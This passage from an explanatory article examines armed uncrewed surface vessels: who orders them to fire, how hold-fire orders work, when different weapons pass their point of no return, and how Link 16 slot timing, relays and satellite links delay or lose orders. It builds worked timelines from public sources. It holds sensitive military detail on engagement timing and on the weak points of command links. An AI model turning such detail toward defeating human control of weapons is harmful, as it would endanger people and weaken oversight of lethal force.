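# Data-link loss in networked autonomous warships and the risk of firing after a hold-fire order

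## What is a networked autonomous warship, and who orders it to fire or hold fire?

A networked autonomous warship is an armed ship or boat that has no crew aboard, steers itself for at least part of a voyage, and receives its targets and orders over radio or satellite links. Navies usually call it an uncrewed (or unmanned) surface vessel. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is aboard. People may steer the vessel remotely, its software may steer it, or the two may share the work. The United States has fired missiles from a handful of these vessels in tests and exercises, and in July 2026 it sent three boats carrying explosives into an Iranian naval base. The people in command of such a vessel are on another ship or ashore, so if they change their minds, the new order has an effect only if it reaches the vessel in time.

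In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed vessel with two missiles patrols 40 nautical miles ahead of the destroyer that controls it. A fast boat is 20 kilometres from the vessel and closing at 35 knots, about 18 metres a second. The destroyer's commander thinks the boat is an attacker and authorises the vessel to fire once the range falls to 18 kilometres, which will take a little under two minutes. After thirty seconds the data link drops. Thirty seconds later a helicopter crew reports that the boat belongs to a friendly coastguard, and the commander orders hold fire, an emergency order to stop firing at a target. The order never reaches the vessel. About fifty seconds later the vessel fires, because its software, working as designed, follows the last instruction it received.

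### Armed uncrewed vessels so far

A vessel much like the one in the example fired two missiles near Hawaii in 2026 during Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a large multinational naval exercise. It was a Saildrone Surveyor, which its maker offers for surveillance and seabed mapping, fitted with a launcher for two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (JAGM). According to Lockheed Martin (2026), the missile's manufacturer, the Surveyor acted on target data for a craft standing in for a fast surface boat, in coordination with the strike group of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt. The launch used the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System (ARES), which Lockheed Martin and Saildrone (2026) call "a remotely operated combat system".

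Neither company names the person who gave the order to fire or says which ship or shore station that person was in. TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* reports that a human made the decision. The term "remotely operated" suggests the same, but the companies' own announcements don't say so. The initials ARES don't clarify this either. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), part of the Navy's surface-weapons research centre, used them for an *Automated* Remote Engagement System that grew out of work on detecting and tracking targets. Neither company connects the two.

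American sea drones struck Bandar Abbas, Iran's main base on the Strait of Hormuz, on 12 July 2026 in a one-way attack, meaning that the boats were themselves the weapons and fired no missiles. Each was a Corsair, a 24-foot boat made by the Texas company Saronic that can carry 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles, according to the company specifications in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack Iran* (2026). In *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026), U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, announced the strike as the first American use of sea drones in combat. The Aviationist (2026) reports that a defence official told USNI News that Central Command had run the operation directly, without the Navy or Task Force 59, the Navy's uncrewed-systems unit in Bahrain.

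The public does not know which officer gave the order or whether anyone could have called the boats back in the last minutes. Central Command released a video that includes footage from a camera aboard one Corsair on its final approach. Since that boat then blew up, it must have sent the footage over some link first, but that link may or may not have been able to carry orders to the boat.

The uncrewed ship that deployed with the Theodore Roosevelt strike group may be unarmed. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, said "Imagine having more guns out there" when he announced the deployment on 14 October 2026. A person familiar with the ship identified it to Bloomberg as Seahawk, a 145-ton, 42-metre vessel from the contractor Leidos, according to *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for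 the First Time* reports that Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021, that its main intended load was surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, and that the Navy has not released its present configuration. Before the group sailed, Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, said in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that he expected the Navy to study how Seahawk might carry missiles, but that it was probably not ready to have the ship deliver them. Seahawk is not known to have fired a weapon, so there is no firing decision to trace. A photograph by Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, does show a sailor operating the ship by local remote control in April 2026.

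An uncrewed vessel had launched a much heavier missile years before. In September 2021 the Pentagon released a video of Ranger, a 59-metre converted supply ship, launching a Standard Missile-6 (SM-6), an extended-range naval missile for use against aircraft and ships, from a container on its aft deck. According to Scott, in *SCO fires SM-6 from LUSV prototype*, the launch probably took place in late 2020, and the targeting data came from a third party. The Pentagon did not say who gave the order to fire.

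Of all these firings, those in Exercise Digital Talon in October 2023 have the plainest official account of who decided to fire. In waters around the Arabian Peninsula, a T38 Devil Ray speedboat fired small guided munitions at a target boat and hit it every time. *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023), a release from NAVCENT, the Navy's Middle East command, says a human operator ashore in Task Force 59's operations centre made the decision. Ukraine has used missile-armed boats in combat, and TechRadar credits its Magura craft with shooting down Russian helicopters.

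The record is small, and much of it comes from the services and companies that staged the events. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses told Military Times that there is not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in the use of uncrewed vessels for strike. There is even less evidence about how people control the vessels during strikes.

### From sensor to launcher

Every shot depends on the same steps. A sensor detects an object. A combat system turns the sensor's reports into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, course, speed and identity. A commander or operator looks at the track and decides whether to fire. The launcher's fire-control computer then works out a firing solution, the aim and timing that should bring the weapon to the target. On a crewed destroyer, all of this can happen within one hull, and a commander who has second thoughts can call across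 the room to stop the shot.

In 2019 the Navy demonstrated an armed 40-foot boat whose weapon operator worked from another ship or from shore. *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019), from NSWC Dahlgren Division, reports that the boat found and followed surface contacts by radar and video. Its machine gun and Hellfire missile system identified targets automatically and alerted the operator. Bob Gripshover, the project's technical manager, said that the machine searches and the human decides on the targets and when to engage them. This design requires the boat to send alerts to the operator and receive the operator's decisions.

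Other experiments have separated the steps of an attack further. In April 2021 the destroyer John Finn fired a missile using a track that crewed and uncrewed systems had built together, according to the U.S. Navy (2021). Ranger also fired using data from another source. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) reports that when air and surface drones from the littoral combat ship Cooperstown sank the retired frigate Simpson in autumn 2025, operations centres ashore coordinated the attack, rather than the people aboard ship.

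When the sensor, commander and launcher are in three different places, tactical data links must connect them. These are radio or satellite networks that pass targets, positions and orders between units in a standard machine-readable form. The launcher needs them to supply both the target's track and permission to fire. If track updates stop, the launcher can aim only at the target's predicted position. If the commander's messages stop, the last permission the launcher received remains in effect. Either stream can fail alone, but if both travel over the same radio, one outage stops both. The vessel then has increasingly outdated target data and an order that nobody can revoke.

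The US Navy has not settled who will command these ships. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said in February 2026 that he was not ready to release a strategy for uncrewed systems while the Navy was still working out their command structure, Breaking Defense reported. His *Fighting Instructions*, also from that month, propose "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which would define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do without waiting for higher headquarters.

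### Approval and veto

How much harm a dead link can do depends on how much of the decision people have already handed to the software. The American vocabulary for this comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Its definitions turn on who selects the target:

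- A **semi-autonomous** weapon is one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. People often say "fully autonomous" when they mean one that nobody supervises.
- An **operator-supervised** autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

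The term "semi-autonomous" sounds more reassuring than it should, because the directive's definition lets software control when to fire as long as a person chose the target. The vessel in the opening example therefore counts as semi-autonomous. The order to hold fire came after the commander had chosen the boat but before the software fired.

A human's choice of target can also become outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted by aircraft 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. The same question could arise at sea, since a group of small boats could scatter just as easily.

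Engineers and lawyers often describe human control of weapons in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each shot, while a human "on the loop" watches and can only veto. Just Security roughly matches the first to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. The two arrangements can look much the same to the operator while the data link works. If the link fails, a weapon that needs approval for each shot will not fire, but one subject only to a veto will continue the engagement because no veto can reach it.

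When a vessel's data link is unreliable, requiring a commander's approval to fire is safer than letting the vessel fire unless vetoed, but this protection ends once the commander approves. A commander who then learns of a mistake before launch can only veto the shot, which requires a working link. The time between approval and launch may be a second or several minutes, depending on how far ahead the commander approved the shot.

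The same hardware can work under either rule. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, recounted by Just Security, that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage. To tell which rule applied to a launch, an observer would need to know the software settings and the orders in force that day, because neither the vessel's hull nor a video of the launch would show them.

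American doctrine may be moving towards having humans veto an AI's actions rather than initiate them. A revision of the Pentagon's targeting principles, approved in April 2026, describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a human initiates them. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply can be consistent with the revision, since the official was describing the present rather than a possible future.

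### Weapons free, weapons tight, weapons hold

Commanders control fire on individual targets and also set standing rules for whole classes of targets. Air-defence units and warships have long used such rules. Under **weapons free**, a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under **weapons tight**, it may fire only at what it has positively identified as hostile. Under **weapons hold**, it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

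The exception for self-defence applies to all three, since U.S. Air Force doctrine treats that right as inherent in every weapon control procedure. How it applies to a vessel with nobody aboard is less clear. The Pentagon's directive provides for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against materiel targets (equipment rather than people), so a launcher might still fire even under weapons hold.

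"Weapons hold" and "hold fire" are easy to confuse. Weapons hold is a general posture that a commander may set hours ahead, before there is anything to shoot at. Hold fire concerns one target in an engagement already under way, usually because someone has discovered a mistake, and it cancels a permission that the unit already has. (Cease fire, in air-defence usage, is weaker: it forbids further shots at the target but lets missiles in flight continue.)

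When the link drops, the standing rule is already aboard and stays at its last setting unless the designers have provided otherwise, so a vessel on weapons tight remains on weapons tight. An emergency order, however, has no effect until it arrives. A commander who expects trouble with the link can therefore tighten the standing rule beforehand, accepting that the vessel may then fail to fire when it should. Weapons tight would not have saved the coastguard boat in the example, because the commander had already judged it hostile and the message correcting that judgement was lost.

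## Until when can a hold-fire order still stop a shot?

If the data link in the coastguard example had stayed up, the commander's order would have reached the vessel about fifty seconds before it fired, and the boat would have been safe. But if the helicopter crew had called a minute later, the missile would already have been in the air, and the boat's safety would have depended on the kind of missile. Every shot has a point of no return, the last moment anyone can still stop it. A shell reaches that point when it leaves the gun, while some cruise missiles can reach it more than an hour after launch.

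### Three orders to stop

*Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), defines the code words that American forces share for radio and text chat. A hold-fire order requires a unit to stop firing at the target and "destroy missiles in flight". Cease fire, the weaker order, lets those missiles continue to intercept while the unit keeps tracking the target. Cease engagement tells air-defence units to stop acting against one particular target. For combat between aircraft, the list specifies that missiles in flight will continue, and NATO's definition applies the same rule to air defence in general.

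Of the three orders, only "hold fire" applies to a missile that has already been launched. If a commander learns that the target is friendly and calls "cease fire" instead, a crew that takes the order literally will let a missile already in flight continue toward the target.

Allies may not share the American meaning of hold fire. ALSSA marks hold fire, but not cease fire, as a term that NATO defines differently, though the entry doesn't give NATO's definition. A multinational task group would need to agree beforehand on what hold fire requires for missiles in flight.

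Several other code words are similar to these orders but don't replace them. "Abort" ends an attack, but only before weapon release. "Check fire" immediately pauses gunfire, and the unit may have to coordinate with others before it resumes. "Bittersweet" warns that someone may be about to hit a friendly or neutral unit, but it doesn't order any action.

ALSSA wrote the list for people who speak or type to each other. An uncrewed vessel needs machine commands, and its designers must decide whether a "stop" button sends the equivalent of hold fire or of cease fire. They must also decide what the vessel's reply means. On the radio, "roger" means only that a message has arrived, while "wilco" means that the receiver will comply. An automatic receipt from the vessel's radio is equivalent to "roger", so the commander can't tell from it whether the launcher has stood down.

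### From detection to intercept

An engagement runs through eight steps: detect, track, identify, assign a weapon, approve, launch, guide and intercept. Young's (1992) systems-engineering thesis, *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, divides a warship's attack on another ship into three steps, detect, control and engage. Eight steps are more useful here because what a hold-fire order can do changes at almost every one.

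When the vessel's radar first detects the coastguard boat, a hold-fire order can't protect it, because the order must designate a target and the boat has no track yet. The commander can only tighten the standing rule for all targets. Once the software has assigned the boat a numbered track, the commander can forbid firing on that track number. This works only if the commander's display and the vessel's computer use the same number for the boat. If they don't, the vessel may follow the order correctly but hold fire on the wrong craft.

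At the identification step, the commander can stop the engagement by changing the boat's label from hostile to friendly, if the software treats the new label as cancelling the attack. The word "hostile" can cause mistakes because in air engagements, when spoken, it means both that the contact is an enemy and that crews are cleared to fire under the rules of engagement. ALSSA warns against confusing this with "hostile" as a data-link identity. If a programmer gave the data-link label the spoken meaning, the software would treat a description of the target as permission to shoot.

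The commander or the software then assigns a weapon. In air defence, the code word for this is "cover", which puts a unit in a position to engage a track but does not tell it to fire. A hold-fire order at this point must reach every vessel with a weapon assigned to the boat, because a second vessel may still attack after the first has stood down.

Before approving a shot, the commander can stop it by withholding approval. After approval, a hold-fire order must pass over the data link and through the vessel's software to the fire-control computer before the missile's motor ignites. If the commander has approved two missiles, an order that arrives too late to stop the first may still stop the second.

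Once the missile is in flight, an order to destroy it depends on two connections. One joins the commander to the vessel, and the other joins the vessel to the missile, by radio or by a radar beam on the target. For an uncrewed vessel, the first connection is the data link. If that link fails, the vessel could still be able to stop the missile but not receive the order to do so.

A missile averaging 300 metres a second would take a little under a minute to reach the approaching boat from 18 kilometres away. Unlike cease fire, hold fire could still stop the shot during that time, if the missile can be aborted in flight. After the intercept, the order's only remaining use is to prevent another shot if the first missed.

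### The point of no return for different weapons

A gun has the earliest cutoff for a hold-fire order, because nobody can stop an ordinary shell after it is fired. If a gun fires every three seconds and each shell takes eight seconds to arrive, two or three shells are already in the air when the order takes effect. Naval gunfire crews use code words to tell a spotter about shells they can no longer stop. "Splash" means that a shell will land in about five seconds, and "neglect" means that the ship fired its last salvo on incorrect data.

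If a missile depends on the ship's radar, a hold-fire order can still prevent a hit well after launch. *Weapons*, an appendix to a National Academies study of naval networks from about 2000, describes the Standard Missile family of the time as using semi-active radar homing in its final phase, which means the ship points a radar beam at the target and the missile steers towards the reflection. Young lists several target illuminators, the radars that produce this beam, among the parts of the Aegis weapon system, the air-defence system on American cruisers and destroyers. If the ship turns the beam away early enough, the missile has nothing to home on and will probably miss. Turning it away in the last second may have no effect, because the missile is already on course to pass within lethal distance of the target.

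Crewed ships face this problem in practice too. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down one American fighter and had a second missile in flight towards another.

A missile that homes on its own reaches its point of no return earlier in the flight, when its seeker takes over. The Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range weapon for ship defence, homes on its target's heat and radio emissions. Other missiles carry a small radar. Aircrews call "pitbull" when such a missile is close enough to its target to use its own radar in a particular search mode, and "cheapshot" when the aircraft has cut the missile's data link before the radar became active. A missile that has lost its link may still fly to where it expects the target to be and search there. Cutting the link therefore cannot be relied on to stop it, whereas removing the radar beam usually stops a semi-active missile. To stop a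 self-homing missile reliably, the launching vessel needs a destruct or divert command that the missile can receive and will carry out. The SM-6 that the uncrewed ship Ranger launched has its own radar, so removing the ship's beam might not have stopped it.

A submarine can control its torpedo without radio. The two exchange information and guidance commands over a fibre-optic line, the National Academies explain, so the crew can steer the torpedo away for as long as the line holds. To control a torpedo it had dropped, an aircraft would need a fibre from the torpedo to a surface buoy and a radio link from the buoy to the aircraft. If either failed, the aircraft would lose control of the torpedo. Sea mines, by contrast, detonate when their sensors recognise a ship's signature, and those in service around 2000 were not part of the Navy's plans for networked weapons. A hold-fire order could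 no longer stop them once they had armed themselves, possibly weeks before a ship passed.

Cruise missiles with a two-way link can have the latest point of no return. The jet-powered Tomahawk has a range of about 1,000 nautical miles, so at an average of 250 metres a second it can fly for roughly two hours. The National Academies expected its Block IV version, then due around 2003, to accept a new target in flight over an ultra-high-frequency satellite channel. An operator could then abort a strike by redirecting the missile to empty desert or sea, but only while it had enough fuel to get there and before it began its final approach.

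Trimble reported in Flight International that the Block IV's two-way link worked only half the time during a year of developmental testing in the early 2000s. Keith Sanders, a Navy official responsible for weapons, called that performance "insufficient". He attributed the problem to the missile's narrow-channel modem and to the way the military allocated satellite time. A separate controller assigned each transmission and strictly enforced its time limit. An operator who wanted to stop a missile therefore needed a satellite slot as well as a working radio, and repeating the message would not have helped until a slot came free. Each missile would have needed its own message. These results are about two decades old, so they don't show the current missile's success rate.

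Some weapons with long flight times have no such link. A bomb that steers by satellite navigation to fixed coordinates needs nothing from its launcher after release. The SLAM-ER, a missile for naval aircraft, was to enter service with a data link that kept a person involved in its guidance, and the Navy planned to add automatic target recognition later. Automatic recognition would let the missile finish an attack after losing the link, but nobody could then call the attack off. The same trade-off applies to any weapon that an uncrewed vessel might carry, because a missile that depends less on its launcher copes better with jamming but is likely to reach its point of no return earlier.

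### Defence against a sea-skimming missile

The least time is available when the vessel has to defend itself against a missile flying just above the waves. The curve of the Earth hides such a missile from a ship's radar until it is close. For a radar at height *h*₁ and a missile at height *h*₂, both in metres, the distance in kilometres at which the missile comes into view is approximately

*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

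The factor 4.12 allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in a normal atmosphere. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5 metres, *d* is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres a second takes a little over 32 seconds.

The commander gets only part of this time. The following calculation uses illustrative assumptions that do not describe any particular ship. The vessel must destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 750 metres a second. The radar and software need ten seconds to detect, track and identify the missile, the launcher needs three seconds, and each message takes one second.

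| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From radar horizon to vessel | 92 s | 32.5 s |
| Less: incoming missile's last 3 km | 10 s | 3.5 s |
| Less: interceptor's flight to 3 km | 4 s | 4 s |
| Less: detecting, tracking and identifying | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less: preparing the launcher | 3 s | 3 s |
| Less: sending the track and the approval | 2 s | 2 s |
| Left for the commander's decision | 63 s | 10 s |

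A commander with a minute can look at a track, ask a question and hear the answer, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the display. For the faster missile, the time left also depends heavily on the link delay. If each message takes five seconds instead of one, the commander has two seconds left. At six seconds each way, no time remains, and the vessel must either fire without asking or not fire at all.

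A commander who waits until the last moment to approve a shot has very little time to reverse the decision. The interceptor launches four seconds after the commander sends the approval and reaches its target four seconds later. A hold-fire order takes a second to arrive, so the commander must send it within three seconds of the approval to prevent the launch. To stop the interceptor in flight, the commander has at most seven seconds from the approval, minus the time the vessel needs to act on the order. How often an order would miss these deadlines depends on how often the link is slow or down.

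Against the slower missile, the commander can regain some of this time by deciding early. If the decision takes ten seconds and the vessel fires at once, the interceptor flies for about 19 seconds and meets the missile about 14 kilometres out. A hold-fire order can still stop the shot during those 19 seconds if the vessel can stop an interceptor in flight. If the interceptor misses, the vessel also has time for another shot. The commander could instead use the same time to wait for better information before firing.

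A higher radar gives more warning. A helicopter's radar at 300 metres could detect the same missile from about 80 kilometres, which gives 269 seconds against the slower missile and 95 against the faster one. But this extra time also depends on a data link, because the helicopter must send its detections to the vessel. If that link drops, the vessel has only the warning from its own radar. The extra warning is also less useful for the ship-defence weapons that the National Academies describe. They needed targeting from the defending ship itself, and reports from elsewhere could only be used to point its sensors. Longer-range missiles could use targeting from another unit.

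This time pressure moved people out of parts of the process long before there were uncrewed ships. Young writes that once radar began to direct anti-aircraft weapons, the sequence from detection to engagement could no longer remain under manual control. The National Academies similarly concluded that a proposed torpedo for destroying incoming torpedoes would have to work largely on its own, because it could tolerate so little delay between detection and release.

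When an uncrewed vessel faces a supersonic missile, a hold-fire order is therefore a poor safeguard against a mistaken shot, even if the link works. If the vessel mistakes a friendly aircraft for such a missile, the aircraft's safety depends on decisions made earlier, such as the standing rule in force, the evidence the software requires before it classifies something as hostile, and the areas where the commander has allowed the vessel to fire.

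### Planned strikes

An attack on a port leaves more time to withdraw the order because the port doesn't move. The National Academies state that attacks on fixed targets are generally not time critical, and that the necessary information has to arrive in time for the daily schedule of air missions. Planning a single Tomahawk strike took about ten images of the route and target. During planning, a commander can withdraw the order by any means that reaches the vessel, and can try again an hour later if the first attempt fails. The commander can also require the vessel to confirm over a working link that the order still stands before it launches. Waiting for that confirmation does little harm when the target is a warehouse, though it would be too dangerous for a vessel under missile attack.

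A longer flight gives an operator more time to stop a shot only if the weapon can receive messages after launch. A missile flying at 250 metres a second takes about 18 minutes to cover 150 nautical miles, which Young uses as the boundary between medium-range and long-range attacks on ships. With a working two-way link, an operator could use most of that time to send a correction, but without one, the shot can't be stopped after launch.

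An operator might be able to stop one-way attack boats, such as the Corsairs at Bandar Abbas, even later because they are slow. At 30 knots, a boat takes nearly 11 minutes to cover its last 10 kilometres. If its link works and its software accepts a recall, an operator could turn it away within sight of the target. But its designers could program it to ignore all messages on the final approach, to protect against jamming and false orders. An operator could then recall it only before it reached the cutoff the designers had set.

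A commander has less time to decide whether to fire at a ship at sea than at a port, but far more than when firing at an incoming missile. A ship travelling at 20 knots moves about 11 kilometres during an 18-minute missile flight. A commander who waits for a clearer identification may therefore lose the target, while one who fires early may need the link to correct the missile's aim as well as to call it off.

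## How do data links delay or lose an order?

The deadlines for stopping an interceptor were based on each message taking one second to arrive. On Link 16, the main tactical data link of the United States and its allies, an order may wait up to 12 seconds before the radio sends it. Designers can calculate that delay in advance and allow for it, but they can't predict when a message will get lost or a link will go down, as it did in the coastguard example.

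### From the console to the launcher

The vessel in that example is 40 nautical miles ahead of the destroyer, too far for a direct Link 16 transmission because the signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014), a guidebook for data-link operators, gives the range as about 25 nautical miles between units on the surface and about 300 when an aircraft is at one end. So suppose the helicopter relays the destroyer's messages to the vessel.

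An operator on the destroyer selects the boat's track, chooses the hold-fire command and confirms it. The ship's equipment writes the order as a standard message and encrypts it, then holds it until the ship's next turn to transmit. The helicopter's terminal receives the message, corrects any errors it can, and repeats it a fraction of a second later. The vessel's terminal decrypts the message and passes it to the combat system, which cancels the firing. The signal takes a quarter of a millisecond to travel the 74 kilometres, so distance adds almost no delay.

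The table adds up the delays for a destroyer that gets one turn every 12 seconds. The waiting and relay times follow from Northrop Grumman's figures, and the others are assumptions.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator enters and confirms the order | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Destroyer formats and encrypts the message | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Message waits for the destroyer's turn | 0 s | 6 s | 12 s |
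| Helicopter relays the message | 0.05 s | 0.14 s | 0.24 s |
| Vessel's terminal checks and decrypts it | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Vessel's software cancels the firing | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **about 4 s** | **about 10 s** | **about 16 s** |

With a working link, the order would have arrived well within the 50 seconds the commander had before the vessel fired, even in the worst case. If the first transmission had arrived garbled and the destroyer had repeated it on its next turn, the total delay would have been 28 seconds.

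Link 16 is a useful example because its timing is public and it has a standard Command message for directing weapons and changing the standing orders that govern them. Public accounts of armed uncrewed vessels don't say whether the vessels receive firing orders over Link 16.

### How time slots set the longest wait

Units on Link 16 share the radio channel by taking turns. The system divides each second into 128 time slots of 7.8125 milliseconds, and 1,536 slots make up a 12-second frame. Before an operation, network designers assign each unit the slots in which it may transmit, and the unit listens during the others. A unit's slots normally recur at even intervals, most often every 3, 6 or 12 seconds, according to Northrop Grumman.

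An order that is ready just after a slot passes must wait the full interval *T* for the next one. Since an operator may press the button at any point in the cycle, the wait is equally likely to be any length from zero to *T*. The average wait is *T*/2, and the chance of waiting longer than *t* seconds is 1 − *t*/*T*. *Enabling Listening Suspension in the Time Slotted Channel Hopping Protocol* (2023) models a different slotted radio network in the same way and finds that the wait for a slot is the largest part of the one-way delay.

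| Slot recurs every | Slots used per frame | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of waiting over 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 8 | 0.75 s | 1.5 s | 0% |
| 3 s | 4 | 1.5 s | 3 s | 33% |
| 6 s | 2 | 3 s | 6 s | 67% |
| 12 s | 1 | 6 s | 12 s | 83% |

In the earlier example of a supersonic missile, the commander's decision and the two messages had to fit into 12 seconds. If the vessel and the commander each get a slot every 12 seconds, each message waits 6 seconds on average, so the two waits alone use up the 12 seconds and leave no time for the decision.

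The interval also determines how soon a commander can take back an approval. In the same example, the interceptor launches three seconds after the approval arrives and reaches its target four seconds after that. If the approval and the hold-fire order use the same series of slots, the order can't leave until the next slot. With slots 12 seconds apart, it leaves five seconds after the interceptor has hit. With slots six seconds apart, it arrives one second before the hit, and with slots three seconds apart, it arrives just as the missile leaves the launcher. Preventing the launch would require an interval shorter than three seconds, however quickly the commander reacts.

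Designers can shorten the interval, since Link 16 allows a unit to transmit many times a second. Outgoing orders need few extra slots because every vessel listening in a slot hears the same transmission. Giving the destroyer a slot every 0.75 seconds uses 16 of the 1,536 slots in a frame, whether it commands two vessels or fifty. Replies need far more because each vessel must have its own slots. Fifty vessels that can each reply every 1.5 seconds need 400 slots per frame, or 800 if a relay has to repeat every reply, which is more than half the frame. A network could therefore deliver orders quickly but still be slow to confirm them.

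### Relays, shared slots and priority

A relay adds little delay. It repeats a message 6 to 31 slots (47 to 242 milliseconds) after receiving it. The greater danger is that it doesn't pass the message on. A relay doesn't repeat a message whose errors it can't correct, and it can't relay anything if its clock has drifted too far from network time.

Some slots are shared by a group of units. In this arrangement, called contention access, each unit picks a slot at random, so two may transmit at once. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a handbook for all four American services, explains that only the units closest to a transmitter then receive its data. A vessel could therefore miss a hold-fire order if a nearer aircraft sent a routine message in the same slot. Dedicated slots avoid such collisions but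 go unused when their owner has nothing to send.

Priority on Link 16 depends largely on how designers divide the slots between functions such as surveillance, air control and weapons coordination. An order in the weapons-coordination slots doesn't queue behind hundreds of radar tracks, which use the surveillance slots, but it may queue behind other weapons messages from the same ship. If those messages fill the next slot, the order has to wait for the one after. When slots come every 12 seconds, this raises the longest wait from 12 seconds to 24. The ship's software can avoid the extra delay by moving the order to the front of the queue, but the order still has to wait for the next slot.

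### Voice and satellite links

A spoken order avoids most of this waiting. Link 16 includes two encrypted voice channels. At the slower of their two speeds, 2,400 bits a second, the terminal fills a 450-bit buffer and passes it on for transmission about five times a second, so a listener would hear "hold fire" almost as soon as the commander said it.

But an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to hear a voice order. A remote operator has to hear it and enter a command, which travels over a data link that adds its own delays. Voice helps most when the person who notices the mistake isn't the one at the console, as with the helicopter crew in the example.

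Voice also fails sooner than data as reception worsens. Northrop Grumman reports that Link 16 speech stays understandable with up to 10 percent of its bits wrong, while encoded data can tolerate 50 percent. Bradley writes in *Operation of Multiple Link 16 Terminals Connected to a Single Host* that the faster voice setting takes up most of the network's capacity, but the slower one sounds poor.

Satellites reach vessels beyond the horizon without a chain of aircraft. *Temporary Laser Inter-Satellite Links in Free-Space Optical Satellite Networks* (2022) calculates a signal's travel time by dividing the length of its path by the speed of light. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 35,800 kilometres up, so a message needs at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down again. A reply takes at least as long to return, so the commander waits at least 0.48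 seconds for it.

A satellite in low orbit, at around 550 kilometres, cuts the trip to about four milliseconds when it is overhead. Each satellite also takes time to handle the message, which the same paper assumes is ten milliseconds. On longer routes, satellites pass the message to each other by laser. In one worked example, *Laser Inter-Satellite Link Setup Delay* (2023) calculates a total of 38 milliseconds, or 138 if the network has to set up a new laser connection. Both kinds of satellite link are much faster than waiting three seconds for a Link 16 slot.

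The rules for sharing a satellite can delay a message far more than the signal's trip up and back does. In the US Navy's method for sending Link 16 messages by satellite, as Northrop Grumman described it in 2014, each unit transmits and then passes the right to transmit to the next. With four units sharing 180 tracks at 2,400 bits a second, one round took 20 to 26 seconds. The method also left out air control and other time-critical functions, so a fast satellite alone wouldn't have made it suitable for emergency orders. Newer satellite channels carry much more data, which shortens each turn.

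### Late, lost or cut off

Latency delays messages but doesn't stop them from arriving. A message can also be lost while the link is working, perhaps because interference has corrupted too much of it. In that case, a second copy may well get through. During an outage nothing gets through, so repeating the order is useless until the link returns.

A link can also appear to work while delivering no new data. In an example from Northrop Grumman, a ship on Link 11, an older naval data link, transmits good data with a strong signal, but none of its tracks appear on another ship's display because an operator there entered the wrong number for the sender. No alarm warns of the mistake. Link 11's encryption device can also enter an alarm state and pass no data until someone presses a button to reset it. A red light shows the fault, but an uncrewed vessel would have nobody aboard to see the light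 or press the button.

A combat system estimates where each track has gone between reports, so a track can keep moving on the screen when no data is arriving. The vessel itself may also stay on the display for some time after its last report. Link 16 units typically report their own positions about every 12 seconds. A draft standard for simulators treats a unit as having left the network after 60 seconds of silence (Sorroche, 2005, *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)*). The Navy's satellite method uses the same threshold.

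Under that rule, the commander in the coastguard example would have had no warning of the lost link when giving the hold-fire order. The link dropped 30 seconds before the order, and the vessel's last position report could have been up to 12 seconds older than that. The display would have kept showing the vessel as connected for 18 to 30 seconds after the order, leaving the commander 21 to 33 seconds to reach the vessel another way before it fired.

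### What a missing acknowledgement means

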